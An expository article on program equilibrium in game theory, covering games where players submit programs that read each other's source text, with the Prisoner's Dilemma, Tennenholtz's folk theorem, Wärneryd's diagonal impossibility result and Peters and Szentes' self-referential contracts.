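# Programmable strategies: games in which each player's strategy is a program in an agreed language

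## Games played by submitted programs

In most games that economists study, each player chooses an action. In a game with programmable strategies, each player submits a computer program, written in a shared language, that chooses the action. In many of these games, the program can first read the other players' programs. This changes what the players can achieve because a program can, for example, cooperate if the other program is of a certain kind and defect otherwise, whereas a player who picks an action directly cannot make it conditional. Theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, using tools from game theory and the theory of computation.

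### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, an example from Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each does best of all by keeping the space closed while the other opens up. Game theorists call a situation with this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they call the two moves cooperate (C) and defect (D). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

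| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An *action* is one of the moves open to a player, here C or D. A *strategy* specifies what the player does in every situation that can arise in the game. When the players move once, simultaneously, a strategy is either an action or a *mixed strategy*, which picks among the actions with fixed probabilities. For example, a player who chooses between C and D by tossing a fair coin earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half against a defector, an average of 1/2.

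A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. Defection is the best response to both cooperation (earning 3 rather than 2) and defection (1 rather than 0). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 2.

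A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average and cooperating earns 2q, so defecting is the best response. Its payoff is lowest when q = 0, so the minimax value is 1. A payoff is *individually rational* if it is at least as high as the player's minimax value. Mutual cooperation is individually rational because it gives each player 2, but it is not an equilibrium of the game.

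### Programs as instructions and as text

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out. In a 1945 report on the design of an early computer, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that a program can serve both as a set of instructions and as a file that the same program or another can read. This file, a finite string of symbols, is the program's *source text*. Tennenholtz builds his theory on von Neumann's observation.

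A program's source text is a string, so another program can take it as input. The simplest use of that input is to compare it, symbol by symbol, with some other text. A much more ambitious use is to work out what the first program would do. An *interpreter* is a program that takes another program's source text, together with an input, and carries out the instructions in the text to produce the same output. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses the older name from computability theory, the universal machine, and stresses that if the program under study never finishes on that input, the universal machine never finishes either.

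A program *halts* when it finishes and returns its output. Some programs halt on certain inputs and run forever on others. A *total program* halts with an action on every input. "Defect" is total because it defects without reading its input. "Run the opponent's program on my own text, then do what it does" is not total, because against a copy of itself it runs the copy, which runs the original, and so on forever without returning an action.

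### The program game

Take any ordinary game and call it the *base game*. In the *program game* built on it, player 1 submits a program p1 and player 2 a program p2. A computer runs each program with the other's source text as input. Writing p1(p2) for the output of p1 when it reads p2, the players' actions are p1(p2) and p2(p1), and player i receives

u_i( p1(p2), p2(p1) ),

where u_i is that player's payoff in the base game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets the game out in this form.

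The input to p1 is the text of p2, which player 2 fixed before anything ran, so the definition is not circular, though it may look as if each action depends on the other. As Rubinstein puts it, a program responds to the whole description of the opponent, not to the opponent's action. A program may try to predict that action, but the rules do not supply it.

Players choose a program from a set of options, so the program game is an ordinary game with its own (very large) payoff table. A small part of that table, covering three programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, is enough to show what changes when players submit programs. The first program always cooperates, the second always defects, and the third, which Howard called MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

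| | Always C | Always D | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **MIRROR** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own program. If both players submit MIRROR, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the two texts no longer match, so the other player's MIRROR defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Two copies of MIRROR are therefore a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and no outside party enforces promises. Tennenholtz, who coined the term, proved a much more general result about which payoffs such equilibria can reach.

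The base game's payoffs are the same, and D still earns more than C against any fixed action. Two copies of "always D" are also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against "always D". Reading source text adds a cooperative equilibrium but does not remove the old one, and players cannot tell from this alone which to expect. MIRROR never does worse than "always D" in this small table, but it can do worse against other programs in the full language. For example, against a program that cooperates only with the exact text of "always D", "always D" earns 3 and MIRROR earns 1.

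### What the agreed language fixes

These games are well defined only if the players share a language, and specifying that language means answering several questions that don't arise in ordinary games.

It must fix which strings count as programs. Tennenholtz does this with a formal grammar, of the kind that computer scientists use to define programming languages. His programs can assign a value to a variable, test whether two things are equal, branch on the result, and issue a command DO(x, y), which plays the first action with probability x and the second with probability y. The program's output can thus be a mixed strategy. (A finite text cannot state every real number exactly, so in practice the machine restricts the players to probabilities of some limited precision.)

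The language must also specify what a program may read. In Tennenholtz's version, the name P1 stands for player 1's source text, P2 for player 2's, and a third name for the text of the program that contains it. With these names, MIRROR takes one line: if P1 = P2, cooperate, else defect. Rubinstein gives each program only the opponent's text, because he finds it less natural for a player to have access to a description of himself. As Oesterheld notes, a skilled programmer can write a program that reproduces its own source text without receiving it as input (a quine), so both versions lead to the same results.

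A player might submit a string that breaks the language's grammar. Tennenholtz gives that player a payoff worse than any in the base game and everyone else a payoff better than any, so nobody has a reason to do it. A valid program that runs forever is harder to handle because the base game needs an action from every player. Tennenholtz leaves loops out of his language, so every program runs from top to bottom and stops. Howard allows loops but requires an answer within a set time or number of steps. Rubinstein allows any program and assigns each player a default action, used if the program never halts or halts with something that is not an action.

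Rubinstein shows that the choice of default action, which a player takes if their program never halts, can change the analysis. In his example, the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to match each other's action, a or b, but disagree about which match is better. If b is the default for both, a program can best respond to every possible opponent by computing the opponent's action and playing the same one. If the opponent's program never halts, neither does this one, so both players default to b and still match. If the players have different defaults, no program can best respond to every opponent.

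### What a program may see of its opponent

If a program receives no information about the opposing program, submitting it has no advantage over choosing an action or a mixed strategy by hand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player should then submit "defect".

A program might instead be given the opponent's past moves. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a computer tournament of this kind. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recruited entrants, mainly experts in game theory, and asked each for a decision rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983), he received fourteen programs of between 4 and 77 lines and added one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The payoffs were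 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The winner was the shortest program, Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move.

The code from that first contest is lost, but the Fortran programs from a second, larger contest with 63 strategies survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them running again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. On every turn, each program received only the opponent's previous move, the turn number, the two running scores, a new random number and its own previous move. It returned 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect, and could store information between turns. Tit for Tat needs only the opponent's previous move, which it copies with a single line of code. It won about 63% of 25,000 reruns of the tournament, and a more complex variant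 by Otto Borufsen won most of the others.

A program known as Champion, after its author, came second in the original contest and twelfth in the revival. Knight and colleagues found that its code never set one of its counters to zero, so in later matches the count could start from a value left by an earlier match. They could not tell whether the fault had affected Axelrod's results, and they ran a corrected version. The uncorrected code is a different strategy depending on whether the machine clears its memory between matches, so a shared language also has to specify whether memory is cleared.

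Entrants in Axelrod's contests could learn about an opponent only by playing it. One entrant, James Graaskamp, wrote a program that tried to recognise a copy of itself. Howard reports that it judged by how the other program played the first 56 moves. A single-move game provides no such record, so a program can base its choice on its opponent only if it is allowed to read the opponent's source code before either side moves. Most of the theory concerns this case.

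Howard presented it as an imaginary tournament. Players cannot tell which individual they are facing, but each program receives the text of its opponent's program. This lets it recognise the opponent's *type*, meaning all players who run the same program. The organiser enters several copies of every submission, and each copy plays every other copy once. Suppose five copies run MIRROR and five always defect. Each MIRROR player earns 2 points from each of the other four MIRROR players and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector earns 1 point from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

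Howard still had to show that a program can recognise itself. A program cannot contain a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. His solution, written in BASIC, has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions word for word as stored data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the stored data twice. It first checks that the opponent's opening lines match the data as instructions, then that the remaining lines match the same data with the label "DATA" in front. Because it uses one stored copy to check both halves, the program does not need a copy of its whole text.

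Howard wanted to examine an old argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Rapoport had discussed in 1966. According to this argument, two perfectly rational players in the same position must reason alike, so each should expect the other to make the same choice, and both should cooperate. Howard called it "clearly an unusual argument". His tournament assumes that the players know each other's algorithms, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational, and one can then check what follows. It identifies a condition under which cooperating with a player like oneself makes sense in a single play, but it does not vindicate the original argument for people, who cannot read each other in this way.

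Howard credits the idea of recognising types to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (whole numbers that encode a program's text) written on their foreheads. He adds that R. Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result about self-recognition in an unpublished 1984 paper. Rubinstein took up the construction in 1998 as a "machine game" for two players, and in 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" and a definition for any number of players.

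## Why strategies that observe each other must be written in a language

MIRROR cooperates with its own text and defects against every other, so two copies of it cooperate. This reasoning does not seem to need texts. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could see the other's strategy before acting, whatever form the strategy took. A player could then cooperate on seeing the same strategy as his own and defect on seeing any other. If both players did this, neither would gain by switching, because the other would defect against any alternative. This apparently holds regardless of which alternatives exist.

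In an equilibrium, each player makes the best choice from a set of available strategies, so a game has to specify that set. Wärneryd (2009) proves in *Observable Strategies* that no such set exists if strategies are fully visible and players may respond to them in any way they like.

### No set contains every response to its own members

If players see each other's strategies before acting, a strategy must be a function that assigns an action to each possible strategy of the opponent.

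Take two players with the same set of actions, A, and call their set of strategies S. If players may respond to what they see in any way at all, S must be the set of all functions from S to A:

S = {s : S → A}

The set S appears on both sides of this equation. If there is only one action, a, the equation has a solution, in which S has a single member, the strategy that plays a against itself. With two or more actions, no set satisfies the equation. Wärneryd's proof is a version of the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

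1. Suppose some set S does satisfy the equation. Each strategy s in S is a function on S, and s is itself a member of S, so there is an action s(s) that s takes against a copy of itself.
2. Construct a new function s′ that responds to each s with an action different from s(s). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, s′ defects against every strategy that cooperates with its own copy and cooperates with every strategy that defects against its own copy. A different action is always available because A has at least two.
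3. Since s′ is a function from S to A, the equation requires it to be in S.
4. But s′ is not the same as any s in S, because the two respond differently to s. So s′ is not in S, which contradicts step 3.

As an example, the table below shows how the three programs from the previous section act against each other. Each entry is the row program's action against the column program, with a program's action against its own copy in bold.

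| | against Always C | against Always D | against MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | **C** | C | C |
| **Always D** | D | **D** | D |
| **MIRROR** | D | D | **C** |
| New strategy | D | C | D |

Reversing the bold entries gives the last row, which differs from every other row in at least one place. Adding it to the set as a fourth strategy does not help, because the same construction then produces a fifth. The proof also covers infinite sets, because it never lists or counts the members of S.

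### Gauthier's two dispositions

Wärneryd aims the proof at a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier. In *Morals by Agreement*, as Wärneryd presents it, Gauthier argued that a truly rational person would become a *constrained maximizer* (CM), who cooperates with other constrained maximizers and otherwise defects, and would make this disposition public. A *straightforward maximizer* (SM) always defects. Suppose that people choose between these two dispositions and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma accordingly. Their payoffs are:

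| | CM | SM |
|---|---|---|
| **CM** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **SM** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two constrained maximizers are in equilibrium here, because either one would get 1 instead of 2 by switching.

Wärneryd asks where all the other dispositions are. There are two possible responses to CM and two to SM, which makes four dispositions, and the table has only two of them. One of the missing two cooperates with both CM and SM (call it "kind"). The other defects against CM and cooperates with SM (call it "contrary"). Once people can have these dispositions, everyone needs a response to them as well:

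| | against CM | against SM | against kind | against contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CM** | C | D | ? | ? |
| **SM** | D | D | ? | ? |
| **Kind** | C | C | ? | ? |
| **Contrary** | D | C | ? | ? |

There are four ways to fill the two blanks in each row, so the four dispositions become 16. "Constrained maximizer" is now a label for four dispositions that agree on how to treat CM and SM but differ on how to treat the newcomers. Each of the 16 needs a response to all 16, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 dispositions. This process never ends, and the next step gives 2^65,536 dispositions, a number with 19,729 digits.

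One could decree that CM and SM are the only strategies allowed. Gauthier's equilibrium would then hold, but in a game that leaves out most of what people could do with the information they have. Gauthier's conclusion could still be right, because a player who defects against everyone except those exactly like him might be in equilibrium in some richer game, as MIRROR is. Wärneryd objects that nobody can check this until someone has specified the richer game.

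### Promises that respond to actions

A player might instead condition on what the opponent does, without looking at the opponent's strategy. Firms and governments seem to do this already. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) mentions firms that promise to match any competitor's price cut and trade agreements under which countries match each other's tariff cuts.

Such promises make sense if one side moves first. Suppose firm A commits to charging a high price if firm B does, and to selling at marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) otherwise. If B believes this and sets its price second, charging the high price is a best response for B.

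Now suppose the firms move simultaneously. If B charges the high price unconditionally, A does better by dropping its promise and slightly undercutting B. To deter A, B needs a conditional promise too, and the natural choice is the same one. But then each firm will charge the high price if the other does and sell at marginal cost if the other doesn't. These promises don't determine the prices, because they are consistent both with two high prices and with two low ones.

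Other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. Two firms might each promise to charge strictly less than the other. Peters and Szentes also imagine two economists in the same department whose contracts each guarantee the highest salary there. In either case, someone outside the game would have to decide what happens, but the players wrote contracts to avoid needing such a mediator.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to check every case. A rule for responding to the opponent's action specifies one action to take if the opponent cooperates and one if the opponent defects, so there are four rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent, and do the opposite of the opponent. An outcome is consistent with a pair of rules if each player's action is the one that player's rule specifies in response to the other's action.

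| Pair of rules | Number of such pairs | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one player always takes the same action | 12 | Exactly one |
| Both match | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Both do the opposite | 1 | Either player cooperates while the other defects |
| One matches, one does the opposite | 2 | None |

So these rules give a definite result only when at least one player ignores the other. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) defines strategies as functions of the other players' actions and acknowledges that it is not always clear which actions these strategies select.

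Rubinstein makes the same point by comparing two reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm, and it does not determine an action when the opponent follows the same rule. "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me" is coherent, because the players can settle whether they are alike before either acts.

Tax law contains a version of this better rule. Peters and Szentes describe how Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live elsewhere if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. The other state needs a conditional law like Pennsylvania's, because if it exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt anyone in return. A reciprocal law is therefore one that exempts residents of any state that has a reciprocal law, so the term appears in its own definition.

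A theorist could add "the reciprocal law" to a list of ordinary laws that set fixed tax rates, and declare that two states with the reciprocal law exempt each other. Gauthier's game has this form, with CM as the special item. Peters and Szentes object that this restricts the available contracts in order to get the desired result. The approach is also inflexible. If one state should grant a full exemption and the other a partial one, the theorist needs two special laws that refer to each other, and more complicated agreements need more special terms. Peters and Szentes want a general language in which players can write ordinary contracts, and a proof that the reciprocal contract is one of them.

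### Strategies as texts, and texts as numbers

Their language has the whole numbers, the usual operations of arithmetic, and logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". A contract is a finite text in this language. Because the alphabet is finite, one can list all finite texts, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and number each one by its position in the list.

The logician Kurt Gödel introduced such numbers, and logicians call the number of a text its *Gödel code*. He used a different method, assigning a number to each symbol and using these numbers as exponents of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. A text whose three symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 2 gets the code 2^3 × 3^1 × 5^2 = 600. Since 600 factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the text from it. Peters and Szentes note that the choice of coding is a matter of convenience.

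A strategy can now be a function that takes a number and returns an action. If the players submit contracts c1 and c2, player 1's action is c1(code(c2)) and player 2's is c2(code(c1)), where code(c) is the Gödel code of c. Every pair of contracts gives exactly one pair of actions, without mediation, because each contract responds to a text that is already complete.

Wärneryd's proof does not apply to this game because the language has no text for some of the possible functions. There are only as many texts as whole numbers, and mathematicians call a set of this size *countable*. The functions from whole numbers to {C, D} form a larger, uncountable set, which one can show with the same diagonal argument. The function s′, which reverses each contract's response to its own code, still exists as a mathematical object. It just has no text in the language, so no player can submit it. (In a programming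 language with loops one can write a program that tries to compute it, but that program never halts when it reads itself.)

By this count, requiring strategies to be written in a language excludes nearly all the functions. But no player could write down an excluded function, explain it to a lawyer or give it to a computer, so the exclusion matters more in theory than in negotiation. For example, in some games no program best responds to every opponent, although a function that does so may exist.

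Replacing strategies with texts also has a drawback that cannot be found by counting. Many texts describe the same function, and a contract can respond differently to two texts that always behave alike. Adding a redundant instruction to MIRROR leaves its responses to other programs almost unchanged, but the original MIRROR now defects against the modified version. Players in a program game see only one of many possible descriptions of each other's plan of action, whereas players in Wärneryd's impossible game would see the full plan itself.

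Peters and Szentes reduce this problem by also allowing contracts that are not programs. A function is *definable* if some statement in their language is true for exactly the function's input-output pairs. For example, the statement "y is 0 or 1, and there is a z such that 2z = x + y" defines the function that returns 0 for even x and 1 for odd x, because x + y is even exactly when y is the correct output. A definable contract can require cooperation with any contract that describes the same function as some model contract, however the opponent words it. No Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape) can do this in general.

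They have another reason to prefer definable functions. A Turing machine may run forever, so a theorist who uses machines has to exclude those that don't halt, a restriction they find arbitrary. A definable function has a value for every input, whether or not any machine can find it. This helps the theorist more than the judge, who could face a contract that requires a definite action and have no method of working out which. The contracts they use to support cooperation are all computable and so avoid this difficulty, and a reader who insists on Turing machines can consider only those.

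### How a text can refer to itself

The reciprocal contract has to cooperate with its own text and nothing else. The obvious way to write it is circular. The contract would say to cooperate if the opponent's code is n, where n is the contract's own code, but changing n changes the text and therefore the code.

When texts are numbered by length, as above, no contract can contain its own code. A contract that includes the digits of n is longer than n written alone, so every numeral from 1 to n comes before it in the list, and its position must be greater than n. A different coding might happen to give a contract the right number, but a theory of contracts cannot depend on that coincidence.

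The solution is to have the contract include instructions for working out its own code. The following English instruction reproduces itself by a similar method:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the phrase once without quotation marks and once with them, and so reproduces the whole instruction. The phrase appears first as a command and then as data for that command.

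A program can compare its reconstructed text with its opponent's instead of printing it, as Howard's BASIC program does. Rubinstein gives a version of this method with only four commands.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is always possible. Suppose a programmer writes a program q(t, y) and wants the input t always to be the program's own text. Kleene's *recursion theorem* guarantees that there is a program p with one input such that p(y) = q(p, y) for every y. So p behaves as q would if q received the text of p as its first input. The construction takes three steps.

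1. For any two-input program x, let self(x) be the text of the one-input program that results from fixing x's first input as the text of x. Producing self(x) takes only editing, and nobody has to run x.
2. Write a program r(x, y) that computes self(x) and then does what q does with self(x) and y. So r(x, y) = q(self(x), y).
3. Let p be self(r).

Running p on y is the same as running r on r and y, by step 1. This gives r(r, y) = q(self(r), y), by step 2. Since self(r) is p, p(y) = q(p, y), as required. If q cooperates when its two inputs are identical and defects otherwise, p is MIRROR.

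The economist Mikio Nakayama uses the recursion theorem to construct what he calls a kinship-recognising program, which cooperates with similar programs as well as with exact copies. Its definition is circular, like the reciprocal tax law, because such a program is one that recognises its opponent as another such program. The theorem proves that such programs exist.

Peters and Szentes carry out the equivalent construction with contracts. They write ⟨x⟩ for the text whose code is x. If that text has a blank in it, ⟨x⟩(x) is the same text with the number x written in the blank. Their starting point is a template with a blank, x:

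c_x(n) = C if n is the code of ⟨x⟩(x), and D otherwise.

This is not yet a contract, because it has no definite target until someone fills in x. But it is a finite text, so it has a code. Call that code k, and write k in the blank:

c_k(n) = C if n is the code of ⟨k⟩(k), and D otherwise.

Decoding k gives ⟨k⟩, the template c_x. Writing k in the template's blank gives the target, c_k, the contract itself. So c_k cooperates if the opponent's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects.

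Suppose the template has code 1,000, and filling its blank with 1,000 produces a contract with code 57,312. The number 57,312 does not appear in the contract. A judge reading the contract finds the number 1,000, looks up the text with that code, writes 1,000 in its blank and computes the code of the result, which is 57,312. The judge then compares 57,312 with the code of the other player's contract.

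As with MIRROR, two copies of c_k are an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because any other contract has a different code. This reciprocal contract follows from the grammar of the language, so nobody has to add it to the list.

The construction also replaces an infinite regress with a finite text. Written out in full, reciprocity means that a state exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts, and so on. Stopping after some number of rounds leaves the original problem in place, because the last state in the chain exempts unconditionally and someone can take advantage of it. In c_k, the condition that the other contract must satisfy is the condition that the other contract imposes, so a single line covers every round.

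Players who need different contracts can use templates with two blanks. Suppose states A and B each have a template with a blank x for the code of A's template and a blank y for the code of B's. A's template grants a full exemption if B's contract has the code of ⟨y⟩(x, y), which is B's template with both blanks filled. B's template grants a partial exemption if A's contract has the code of ⟨x⟩(x, y). Filling the blanks in both templates with the two template codes produces two contracts that refer to each other.

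### Other reasons to treat players as programs

A theory can reasonably take strategies to be programs when players submit computer programs to act for them, as in the games studied in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) apply the word "program" more broadly, to company bylaws, national constitutions and the numerical weights of AI models.

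Bylaws and constitutions fit the theory less well than software does. Like the promises to match a competitor's price, they are finite texts, but writing a strategy down accomplishes little unless the players also agree on a rule that determines a single action from every combination of texts. A computer supplies that rule for software, while a constitution depends on courts, which may disagree.

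In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) observe that most models of mutually visible strategies use symbolic programs, whereas modern learning systems consist of long lists of adjustable numbers, or weights. In their model, each player chooses numbers of this kind, called parameters, and a fixed formula turns both players' choices into probabilities of each action. In the simplest case, player 1 chooses a number θ1 between two limits, player 2 chooses θ2, and player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ1 + γθ2). Here σ converts any number into a probability, and γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter.

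The parameters vary continuously, so this game has uncountably many strategies, and none of them needs to be a text. It is nevertheless well defined. Players choose only their parameters, and they cannot choose the formula, so they never get the freedom to respond in every possible way that made Wärneryd's set impossible. His theorem therefore does not strictly force anyone to use a language. It forces a restriction of some kind, and languages are one way to impose it. (On an actual computer even the parameters are finite strings of digits, so the contrast with programs is one of mathematical convenience.)

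Economists have also argued that human players are, in the relevant respect, programs. Binmore's two-part article *Modeling Rational Players* (1987, 1988) was an early influence. Its second part explores what modelling rational players as computing machines involves. Rubinstein reaches the same model from Wärneryd's difficulty. He reasons that if a player's type could be any function of the opponent's type, the set of types would have to be larger than itself. He therefore takes a type to be an algorithm that reads a finite description of the opponent's algorithm.

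The wider justification is the *Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a finite set of rules. The thesis concerns an informal idea, so nobody can prove it as a theorem. The main evidence for it is that mathematicians proposed many different definitions of computation, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. It implies that some program can express the strategy of any player who decides by following rules. It also implies that the choice of general-purpose programming language affects the text of the programs but not which functions they can compute.

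Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, had Turing machines play a game after receiving all the relevant information about it, and proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Allowing only computable strategies can also change which equilibria survive. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for both players, who can talk before they play. When he required both the strategies and the disturbances to them to be computable, only the efficient payoff remained.

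Church's thesis is a weaker reason to model people as programs than it looks, because it concerns calculation by explicit rules, and people may choose in other ways. Covering every choice a person makes would require a claim about nature. *Odifreddi on Church's Thesis*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes one such claim, called "Thesis M", which holds that any discrete physical system that follows local mechanical laws behaves computably. Even if Thesis M is true, a person may not be a system of this kind.

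Even if people are computable, a program game also assumes that their opponents can read their programs. Rubinstein calls this assumption "very strong" because it goes well beyond knowing how an opponent behaves in equilibrium. He also doubts that computability is the most important limit on human reasoning. Limits on time, machine size and the ability to compute and observe seem to him to cause more interesting difficulties.

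Peters and Szentes give the best argument for a common language, which is that it makes the outcome of every combination of contracts definite without limiting the players to contracts that a theorist has picked in advance. A player who submits a definable contract knows that it produces an action whatever text the opponent submits, even nonsense, since nonsense has a code too. The players must agree on the language, but they don't have to agree to use Gödel codes, because the coding is itself definable and a player can write it into the contract. Peters and Szentes (2012) kept the requirement of a common language in the published version of the paper. Szentes (2013), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, adopted it for situations in which several principals, such as employers, write contracts for several agents.

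A program game can have definite outcomes without a rich language. Duclaux and colleagues define one with a finite set of programs that both players share. They require only that every program halts with an action when it reads any other, and that for each action the set includes a program that always plays it. Every pair of programs then has a payoff, so Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. But whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on which programs are in the set. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself are an equilibrium if the set includes that program, but someone has to decide to include it. Peters and Szentes would object to this for the same reason they object to adding a reciprocal law by hand.

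### Other ways to restrict the game

Some restriction is unavoidable, and using programs is one modelling choice. Wärneryd prefers to restrict what players observe. They see only which of a few broad classes the opponent's strategy belongs to, but can respond to that however they like. With two classes and two actions there are exactly four strategies, so the set of strategies does not grow endlessly as Gauthier's dispositions do. Duclaux and colleagues combine this idea with programs. In one version of their game, a program receives a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs instead of the text of the opponent's program. They call the rule that produces this distribution a transparency map.

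One can also restrict the commitments that players may make, without limiting what they observe. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that several papers avoid the infinite regress in this way, including one by Ehud Kalai and colleagues on commitment devices. Celik and Peters's own model does too. Each player's contract contains a list of joint arrangements, which bind everyone if all the lists are identical. Otherwise the contracts are void and each player acts freely. Because a contract depends on the others only through this comparison of lists, players don't need a response to every conceivable contract.

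This suits marriages and cartels, two of their examples, where an agreement either takes effect for everybody or fails. By design, it rules out other promises, such as a firm's commitment to slash its price if a rival refuses to join the cartel. The firm could write that commitment in the language of Peters and Szentes. That language can also express at least some of the restricted schemes. Peters and Szentes report that the devices Kalai and colleagues use to support equilibria are definable functions, provided their probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

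## Which outcomes programs can support by comparing texts

A shared language gives every combination of programs a definite outcome. The possible equilibrium outcomes depend on what information the programs can get about each other. Programs can support a wide range of agreements just by comparing texts symbol by symbol, as MIRROR does.

### A language that can only compare

Tennenholtz uses MIRROR to prove that mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player submits MIRROR and the other submits any different text, MIRROR defects, so the other player gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is less than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

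Because his language has no loops, one can verify that a program halts by checking that every branch ends in a DO command with a definite action. The language also has no command for running another program, searching its text or quoting a text in full. In a two-player game, all a program can check about its opponent is therefore whether their texts are identical.

Suppose two players submit different texts. Each program then plays whatever its author chose for a mismatch. If one player switches to a third text, the texts still don't match, so the opponent's program plays as before. The player can therefore try any action against it. This means the original pair is an equilibrium only if the players were already playing a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. So in this language, two players can cooperate in equilibrium in that game only if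 they submit the same text, symbol for symbol.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Players who submit the same text can still take different actions. The language includes the name MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player who submitted the program, so the text can specify an action for each player number.

Tennenholtz uses this to prove a *folk theorem*, the result that every feasible, individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium. By "feasible" he means that the players can obtain the payoffs using independent mixed strategies. Economists already had folk theorems for repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a deviator in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the punishment can happen in that round because the programs read the deviator's text before they act.

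The program for n players begins with a table of n² strategies. The entry X(i, i) is player i's part in the agreement. The entry X(i, j) is what player j does to help hold player i to the minimax value. The program then takes these steps:

1. Compare each other player's text with this one, starting with the lowest-numbered player.
2. If player k's text is different, play X(k, MY INDEX) and stop.
3. If all the texts match, play X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX).

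If everyone submits this program, everyone plays the agreed strategies. If one player submits something else, the other programs detect it and hold that player to their minimax value. The agreement gives each player at least that much, so nobody gains by deviating alone.

For example, suppose player 1 agrees to cooperate always and player 2 to cooperate with probability 0.6. In the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are therefore:

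- player 1: 1 − p + 2q
- player 2: 1 − q + 2p

With p = 1 and q = 0.6, player 1 gets 1.2 and player 2 gets 2.4. If player 1 submits a different text, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Player 2 likewise gets at most 1 by submitting a different text. Neither player gains by switching, so the unequal agreement is an equilibrium.

The formulas also show how unequal an agreement can be. Both players get at least 1 when neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other (2q ≥ p and 2p ≥ q). If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 can cooperate with a probability as low as 0.5. At that minimum, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.5.

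Tennenholtz also states the converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax value. Peters and Szentes object that his theorem does not rule out such equilibria, but a short argument rules them out for his own language. Any text that nobody else has submitted fails every comparison, so the other programs respond to all such texts in the same way. A player can therefore submit a new text that plays a best response to what the others will do, which earns at least the minimax value. The argument fails in a richer language, where programs might respond differently to each new text. Peters and Szentes deal with this by allowing contracts that leave a player free to choose any action after seeing everyone's contracts.

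Neither Tennenholtz's program nor the corresponding contract in Peters and Szentes protects an agreement against players who deviate together. If two players in a game of three or more submit texts other than the agreed one, Tennenholtz's program punishes only the lower-numbered player. The contract punishes only when exactly one player has deviated. Punishing lone deviators is enough for a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

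### Correlated play

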